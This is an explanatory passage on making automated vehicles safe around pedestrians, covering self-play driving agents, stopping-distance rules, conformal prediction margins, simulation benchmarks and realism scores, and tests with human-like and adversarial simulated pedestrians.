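*Building Reliable Sim Driving Agents by Scaling Self-Play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated driving agents trained on a single graphics processor in about a day. On 10,000 traffic scenes not used in training, the agents reached their goals 99.8 per cent of the time, and fewer than 0.8 per cent collided or left the road. But the scenes last only about nine seconds, so a rate of 0.8 per cent would mean an incident roughly every 19 minutes of driving.

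All this assumes that other people behave like the agents in training. On the narrow pavement described earlier, agents trained together may learn to always pass on the left, so that they never block each other. If people in the real town pass on the right, the same agents will block somebody at every meeting. This problem doesn't show up in their training score, which is perfect under either convention. Training for longer doesn't help, because the agents have already found an equilibrium.

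In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested agents with real people in a cooperative cooking game. Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well together but much worse with human partners. Agents trained with even a simple model of human play did better with people.

The remedy is to add some human data, and a little may be enough. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) showed in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* that a few examples of a group's behaviour made agents much more likely to learn that group's convention, including in a simple traffic game. The examples only have to show the agents which of several workable conventions to adopt, not how to drive.

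Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) applied a similar idea to recorded traffic scenes in *Human-Compatible Driving Partners through Data-Regularized Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. They subtracted a small penalty whenever the agents departed from a policy that imitated human drivers:

training score = reward − λ × difference from the human policy

With only 30 minutes of human demonstrations, the agents reached their goals 93 per cent of the time and collided 3 per cent of the time. They also drove more like the recorded people and scored better on indirect measures of coordination with them, especially in scenes with a lot of interaction. But a larger λ also makes the agents copy more of people's mistakes. The demonstrations came from drivers, so a developer who wanted simulated pedestrians to follow local habits would need recordings of people on foot in that city, and would have to update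 them as those people got used to automated vehicles.

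## How can a vehicle be made safe, and tested, when its predictions may be wrong?

However a developer models the people around a vehicle, some of them will do something to which the model assigned a low probability. The vehicle can drive in a way that allows for these prediction errors. Its developers also need tests that reveal the errors before anyone gets hurt, and most of those tests depend on a model of pedestrians too.

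### Safe whatever the pedestrian does

A vehicle that can always stop in time does not need to predict what people will do. Its stopping distance, which is the near edge of the trust zone described earlier, is v × t + v² / (2 × b), where v is speed, t is reaction time and b is braking deceleration. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, a vehicle needs about 21.7 metres to stop from 13.4 metres per second (30 miles an hour) and 11.1 metres to stop from 8.9 metres per second (20 miles an hour). If someone steps out 11.1 metres ahead, the slower vehicle stops just short of them. The faster one travels 6.7 metres before it begins to brake and hits them at 11.3 metres per second.

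A pedestrian's *reachable set* is all the places they could be at a given moment. For someone who can run at u metres per second, it is roughly a circle whose radius grows by u metres every second. At 3 metres per second, the radius is about 6 metres by the time the slower vehicle has stopped, enough to cover the pavement and the nearest lane.

Under a fully worst-case rule, the vehicle must at every moment be able to do one of two things: stop before the place where the pedestrian could enter its path, or get there first. A person standing s metres from the path needs s/u seconds to reach it. The vehicle can stop if it is at least its stopping distance away, and it gets there first if it is no more than v × s/u away. Between these distances it can do neither, and this dangerous stretch disappears only if

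v ≤ 2 × b × (s/u − t)

For a person who might run at 3 metres per second from 3 metres away, the limit is 6 metres per second. From 2 metres away, it is 2 metres per second, which is a brisk walk. Within 1.5 metres, no steady speed is low enough, because the person could be in the vehicle's path before it had reacted at all. (This considers only the front of the vehicle. Somebody could still run into its side.)

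On a street with narrow pavements, almost everyone stands that close. The rule must also allow for a person hidden behind each parked van. A vehicle that followed it would stop for the first bystander and stay there. Better forecasts can't prevent this kind of freezing, because the rule doesn't use forecasts.

### Limiting what the vehicle must assume

In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a less demanding standard called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. It requires the vehicle to be able to avoid a collision as long as others behave within reasonable limits, which someone must state as numbers.

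Their simplest case is following another car. If the car ahead might stop dead, a vehicle at 13.4 metres per second has to stay 21.7 metres behind it. If the car ahead is travelling at the same speed and brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared, it will itself cover 11.2 metres while stopping, so a gap of about 10.4 metres is enough. (The full rule also allows for the follower accelerating before it reacts.)

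Applying the same idea to a pedestrian at the kerb makes a large difference. The table gives the highest steady speed at which the vehicle could pass the pedestrian under the formula above.

| Distance from the vehicle's path | If they might run at 3 m/s | If they walk at no more than 1.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | None | 2.6 m/s |
| 1.5 m | None | 6.9 m/s |
| 2 m | 2 m/s | 11.1 m/s |
| 3 m | 6 m/s | 19.7 m/s |

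The lower limit lets traffic move, but the guarantee doesn't cover a child who runs after a ball. If the vehicle hits the child, it may be blameless and still have caused a death that a slower vehicle would have avoided. A 2022 standard from the engineering body IEEE lists the kinds of assumption that such safety models should make, but leaves others to choose the values. Developers could vary the values by place, for example by assuming that pedestrians near a school may run.

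Such bounds also depend less on identifying objects. In the Tempe crash, a rule that treated any unidentified object as able to move at walking speed would have required braking much earlier.

### Margins from past mistakes

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, uses the software's past forecasting errors to set a safety margin. Suppose the software has forecast where each of 99 pedestrians would be two seconds later, and engineers rank the 99 errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 0.8 metres, the software draws a circle with that radius around its forecast for the next pedestrian, who will be inside it with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

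The reason is simple. If the next encounter arises in the same way as the first 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the smallest 90 is 90 in 100. In general, with n past errors and a permitted miss rate α, the radius is the error whose rank is

(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Nothing in this argument requires the forecaster to be any good. A poor one just gets larger circles.

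However, the guarantee is an average over encounters, so it can hold even if the circle misses one group of pedestrians every time. If 5 per cent of pedestrians run and the circle never contains them, it still meets the 90 per cent target as long as it contains 95 per cent of everyone else. Low miss rates also require a lot of data. For a miss rate of one in a million, the formula needs at least 999,999 past encounters, because with fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of recorded errors.

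The condition that the next encounter arises in the same way as the earlier ones is harder to meet, because the vehicle's driving affects the data it collects. Suppose engineers collect the 99 errors while the vehicle is driving cautiously. Once it starts using the circles, it passes people more closely. Three pedestrians in ten now hesitate or step back, and the circle misses 40 per cent of these, compared with 10 per cent of the others. The overall miss rate is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 19 per cent, nearly twice the promised 10 per cent. If the engineers enlarge the circles, the vehicle will drive differently again, and pedestrians will change how they respond.

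One remedy is to adjust the radius continually. If the software adds 9 centimetres after each miss and removes 1 centimetre after each success, the radius settles where one encounter in ten is a miss, even if pedestrians slowly change their habits. This controls the long-run miss rate but not the chance of a miss in the next encounter. Just after a software update, when pedestrians' reactions have changed most, the radius may be too small, and the software enlarges it only after misses occur.

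### One first move for several futures

A planner that searches for a single path that is safe in every possible future often finds none, and the vehicle freezes. A *branching plan* can avoid this by combining one immediate action with a different continuation for each future. The vehicle doesn't need to determine which future is occurring until the branches separate.

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 8 metres per second towards someone who may or may not step out, and will know more in half a second. If it reacts and brakes as in the earlier examples, it needs 9.3 metres to stop from that speed. If the person is 16 metres away, the vehicle can safely hold its speed for the half-second, because it will still have 12 metres left. If the person is 12 metres away, holding speed would leave only 8 metres, which is too little to stop in. Slowing at 2 metres per second squared for the half-second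 would instead leave 8.25 metres and bring the speed down to 7 metres per second, from which the vehicle needs 7.6 metres to stop. It can then still stop if the person steps out, and is only slightly delayed if they don't.

If the person remains undecided, the vehicle repeats the calculation and slows further each time, until it is creeping or has stopped just short of the crossing. It loses more time only if the uncertainty persists, whereas a planner that must commit to one path stops at once.

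The method protects the vehicle only in the futures that its designers or its forecaster included. A plan with branches for a pedestrian who crosses and one who waits may have none for a pedestrian who crosses halfway, drops a phone and turns back. Adding branches also takes more computing time, especially when there are many road users.

### Changing the street

A city can also reduce the need for prediction by installing traffic lights, which set in advance who goes first, as one did for the players in the Chicken game. But pedestrians then have to wait. If a light gives them 15 seconds in every minute, someone who arrives at a random moment waits 17 seconds on average. Some people cross against the signal, as the woman in the San Francisco collision did, so vehicles still need a margin for error at traffic lights.

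Lower speed limits help even when someone breaks the rules. Slowing from 30 to 20 miles an hour shortens the stopping distance by 10.6 metres, which makes every requirement calculated above easier to meet.

Clear sight lines let the vehicle use that distance. Imagine a street where parked cars stand 1.5 metres to the side of the vehicle's sensor and pedestrians wait 3.5 metres to the side. To see a waiting pedestrian from D metres before the crossing, the sensor needs the last part of the kerb to be free of parked cars, over a length of

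D × (1 − 1.5/3.5) = 0.57 × D

If D is the stopping distance, about 6 metres of kerb needs to be clear at 20 miles an hour and about 12 metres at 30. California bans parking within about 6 metres of most crossings on the approach side, which would be enough on this street at 20 miles an hour but not at 30.

These measures also work for human drivers, and they don't require the software to predict anyone's behavior correctly. But a city can't put a signal everywhere people want to cross, and rebuilding streets takes years. For some time, then, automated vehicles will have to use streets where drivers and pedestrians negotiate who goes first.

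### The pedestrian who walks on regardless

The cheapest way to test new driving software is to let it drive through a recording of real traffic. In such an *open-loop* test, the other road users repeat what they did in the recording. Waymo's *Sim Agents*, which introduces a public simulation benchmark, points out that this method has a basic flaw because recorded road users can't respond when the vehicle departs from what was recorded.

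Suppose that in the recording a car passes a crossing at 4.5 seconds and a pedestrian steps out behind it at 5 seconds. In the test, the new software slows the car to let the pedestrian go first, so the car would reach the crossing at 6 seconds. The recorded pedestrian still steps out at 5 seconds, now in front of the car, so the test may record a collision and fail the software because it yielded. A real person would have seen the car slowing and either crossed earlier or waited.

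A test that replays recorded traffic can also pass software that should fail. If the new software slows the vehicle and then speeds up again, the recorded pedestrian still stays on the kerb, because the car in the recording never slowed. On a real street, that person might well have thought the vehicle was yielding and stepped out just as it accelerated.

A related kind of open-loop test measures the distance in metres between a road user's predicted and actual positions. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), these errors are still the main way to evaluate models, although mounting evidence shows that they correlate poorly with how well the same models behave when they control simulated road users who can react.

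In *Beyond RMSE*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022) looked for specific human habits in the output of three forecasting models. They trained all three on the same recordings of two American motorways and had them predict each vehicle's path over the next five seconds. The models' typical errors at five seconds were 4.5, 5.6 and 6.2 metres.

All three models reproduced one pattern in the recordings almost perfectly. When a car joining the motorway and a car already on it were heading for the same spot, the one with a clear lead went first. But one of the models forecasts each vehicle without any information about the others, so a model can pass this test without representing interaction.

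The second habit is that drivers sometimes change lanes to make room for a car that is joining. On one of the motorways, human drivers did this significantly more often when the two cars were due to arrive within a second of each other, and none of the models reproduced the difference. That result is weak statistical evidence, since it appeared for only one of five time windows on one of two roads. A better reason to distrust average error is that the model with the smallest error predicted the fewest of these lane changes on both roads. If few drivers change lanes, a model can have a low average error even when it predicts no lane changes at all.

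The study covers cars, and newer models may do better, but a pedestrian model with a low average error can still fail in the same way.

### Simulated traffic that reacts

In a *closed-loop* test, simulated road users respond to the vehicle, so the quality of the test depends on how realistic their responses are. The best-known measure of this is the realism score in Waymo's benchmark. According to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a model is given a map and about a second of recorded movement, and must generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users at once.

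The score compares features such as speed, distance to the nearest road user and distance to the road's edge. For each feature, the software sorts the simulated values into bins and checks what share of them, P, falls into the same bin as each recorded value. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, give the formula:

score = Σ weight of feature × (product of P over all N recorded values)^(1/N)

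The bins combine all the moments of a scene, so even a perfect copy doesn't score 1. If a pedestrian walks slowly for half the scene and fast for the other half, a perfect copy has half its speeds in each of two bins. P is then 0.5 at every moment, and the score for speed is also 0.5.

*Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists several results from the 2025 leaderboard. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) adds a result for SUMO, a simulator in which road users follow hand-written rules.

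| Simulated traffic | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Everyone keeps a constant velocity | 0.399 |
| SUMO, on the 2024 version of the score | 0.653 |
| Road users with adjustable driving styles (Lu and colleagues) | 0.715 |
| SMART-R1, a fine-tuned version of SMART | 0.786 |
| RLFTSim (Ahmadi and colleagues) | 0.787 |
| The recording itself, in an evaluation from 2024 | 0.833 |

The leading models now score almost the same. In Ahmadi and colleagues' comparison, RLFTSim scored 0.0006 higher than the next model, and the standard error on a similar set of scenes was about 0.0003. The scores in that comparison are slightly higher than the official ones because Ahmadi and colleagues gave every model full marks for obeying traffic lights, a measure Waymo added to the score in 2025. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company is holding no formal competitions in 2026, though the leaderboards remain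 open.

Ahmadi and colleagues got their result by using the realism score as the training reward. This is a sensible way to improve a simulator if the score measures realism accurately, but it makes a high score weaker evidence of realism, because training also rewards any behaviour that the score wrongly rates as realistic. They acknowledge that the levelling-off may partly reflect flaws in the score. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse asks more generally whether any single number can capture how human-like a driving policy is.

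A simulator can also score well on realism and still have obvious faults. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, tested a leading simulator that scored 0.765 for realism but had a collision rate of 4.7 per cent over eight seconds. At that rate, more than four in five road users would collide within five minutes.

They trace some of the faults to how companies collect recordings. If a car brakes for an obstacle that the recording vehicle's sensors can't detect, the recording contains a stop with no visible cause, and a model trained on it learns to stop for no reason. Wang, Xiang and colleagues added a second network that takes in the whole simulated scene and steers the simulator away from unreasonable movements. This reduced collisions by 31 per cent and traffic violations by 33 per cent.

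A more basic limitation for testing an automated vehicle is that the score is higher for traffic that resembles the recording. It doesn't measure how people would respond to a vehicle that drives unlike any car in the recording, which is what a developer wants to know.

Developers may also want to ask what would happen if road users were more careful or more hurried than usual. Lu and colleagues built a simulator with adjustable preferences for this purpose, but adjusting a preference can give misleading results. When they turned up the preference for low speed in an early version, 76 per cent of the simulated road users stalled, and that version therefore scored six times as well on the low-speed measure as the final version did. The researchers now check separately that the road users keep moving.

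### Dangerous but believable pedestrians

Ordinary simulated traffic rarely produces a close call, so developers also search for difficult cases. The easiest method is to program a pedestrian who tries to get hit, but a vehicle tuned to avoid hitting that pedestrian may brake unnecessarily for everyone else.

*Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, 2026) presents a search for dangerous encounters between vehicles and pedestrians who behave realistically. The study used a model by Markkula and colleagues that reproduces five human habits at crossings to simulate pedestrians at a zebra crossing in the CARLA simulator, with a vehicle approaching at 30 kilometres an hour.

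First they compared this model with CARLA's standard pedestrian, which follows a route with only simple avoidance. The human-like pedestrians crossed first about 10 per cent of the time when the vehicle was 6 seconds away and nearly always when it was 18 seconds away. None was hit in 80 runs, though that result is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 4 per cent. The standard pedestrian was hit several times. With CARLA's own driving software, the standard pedestrian caused abrupt braking in more than 80 per cent of encounters at 6 seconds, compared with less than 20 per cent for the human-like pedestrians. A developer who tested only with the standard pedestrian might therefore spend time fixing problems that real people wouldn't cause.

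The researchers then simulated 100 different people and searched for the starting moment that was most dangerous for each. They measured danger by the time between the two parties passing the point where their paths cross, and counted anything below 1.5 seconds as unsafe. Eight of the 100 people fell below that limit, and only on some runs.

Finally, they tuned the distance at which CARLA's driving software starts an emergency stop. They tuned it separately on the eight dangerous cases, on eight randomly chosen human-like cases, and on a rule-based jaywalker who may dash out, freeze in the road or turn back. The table shows how each version did with the 100 human-like pedestrians at their most dangerous moments.

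| Tuned on | Average gap in time | Smallest gap | Abrupt braking | Time lost per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default setting) | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Dangerous human-like cases | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random human-like cases | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Jaywalker | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Random cases left some encounters unsafe, which is a good argument for searching for rare cases. The jaywalker made the vehicle safe but jerky and slower. Wang, Dogar and colleagues call this vehicle over-cautious, although it was only a quarter of a second slower per encounter.

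The comparison also favours the versions tuned on human-like cases, because the final test used the same pedestrian model and even the same eight dangerous cases. If one real pedestrian in a thousand does freeze or turn back, tuning on the jaywalker may justify the extra quarter of a second. A developer could use believable pedestrians to tune comfort and delay, and extreme ones to check that the vehicle doesn't hit anyone it could have stopped for.

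Modeling what people do when a collision is imminent requires recordings of close calls, which are scarce. For *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026), Pu, Xie and colleagues searched 250,000 recorded scenes from six American cities. They found 411 safety-critical encounters between a pedestrian and the automated test vehicle that made the recordings, and 2,404 between a pedestrian and another vehicle. They trained a separate simulated pedestrian on each set.

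Pedestrians in the study reacted sooner to the automated vehicle than to other cars, crossed more slowly in front of it and yielded to it more often. They may have recognised it by its conspicuous sensors and taken more care. But it may also have driven differently from the other cars, and its sensors could observe people near it better than people near other cars, so recognition may not explain the difference. The study also counted an encounter if the software predicted a collision less than 5 seconds away for at least a second, a loose threshold that many ordinary negotiations at a kerb would meet.

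During training, the simulated pedestrian could dodge the vehicle, but the vehicle followed its recorded path. The open-loop test has the opposite flaw. The model can learn how people avoid a vehicle that doesn't react to them, but not how the two keep adjusting to each other when the vehicle swerves or brakes in response.

### Measuring the other person's experience

A vehicle can avoid every collision and still cause difficulty for the people around it. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) proposes measuring four things: how the encounter affects people (whether they feel safe, for instance), how they perceive the vehicle's behaviour, how much effort the encounter takes them, and how well the vehicle performs.

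The researchers tried this on the influence-aware planner by Sadigh and colleagues, adapted to a virtual-reality motorway. Twenty drivers took part in pairs. The researchers told each pair that they would meet only each other, but in half of the trials the other car was automated. The automated and human-driven cars merged in similar ways. Collisions occurred in about 3 per cent of the trials with an automated car and 1 per cent of those without. This difference was not statistically significant, but with only 14 collisions the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

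The other measures differed between the two kinds of car. People looked longer at the automated car and felt safe less often after meeting it. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of some colours behaved differently, though they didn't know that colour marked the automated ones. One said that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do".

Longer looks may reflect caution as much as mental effort, and the participants had no mirrors, so they had to turn their heads to see the other car. The study also provides no direct evidence about pedestrians. But pedestrians can have similar complaints. In the experiment by Varga and colleagues, some weren't sure whether the vehicle had detected them. Simulated pedestrians can't report such doubts, so tests with real people remain necessary even if the simulators become excellent.

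### What a wrong pedestrian model can still show

Every simulated pedestrian behaves unrealistically in some respect, and whether this matters depends on what the simulation is used to find out. Suppose a vehicle brakes too late in one crossing in 1,000. If simulated pedestrians step back in time in 99 per cent of these cases, but real pedestrians do so in only 90 per cent, the simulator will predict one collision in 100,000 crossings when the true rate is one in 10,000. Simulating a billion crossings would make the prediction very precise, but it would still be ten times too low.

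A simulator like this can't establish a crash rate or show that a vehicle is safe. It also can't show that people will step out more often once they learn that the vehicle stops for them, unless someone has built that learning into it.

Simulation can find faults even when its pedestrians are unrealistic in some ways. If a simulated person walks steadily across the road in plain view and the vehicle doesn't brake, the software has a defect. The developer needs to confirm that a real person could plausibly behave like this, but doesn't need to know how often people do. Simulation is also good at exposing computing delays, errors in switching between planning rules, and situations in which the vehicle was going too fast to stop in time, whatever the pedestrian did.

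Comparing two versions of the software is harder. A more assertive version may look better if the simulated pedestrians are timid and let it pass, but worse if they are bold and don't. Developers can run the comparison with several pedestrian models that all fit the available recordings. If one version does better with every model, its advantage probably doesn't depend on the details of the pedestrian model. If which version does better depends on the model, more simulation won't settle the question, and the developers have to find out how bold pedestrians are on the streets where the vehicle will drive.
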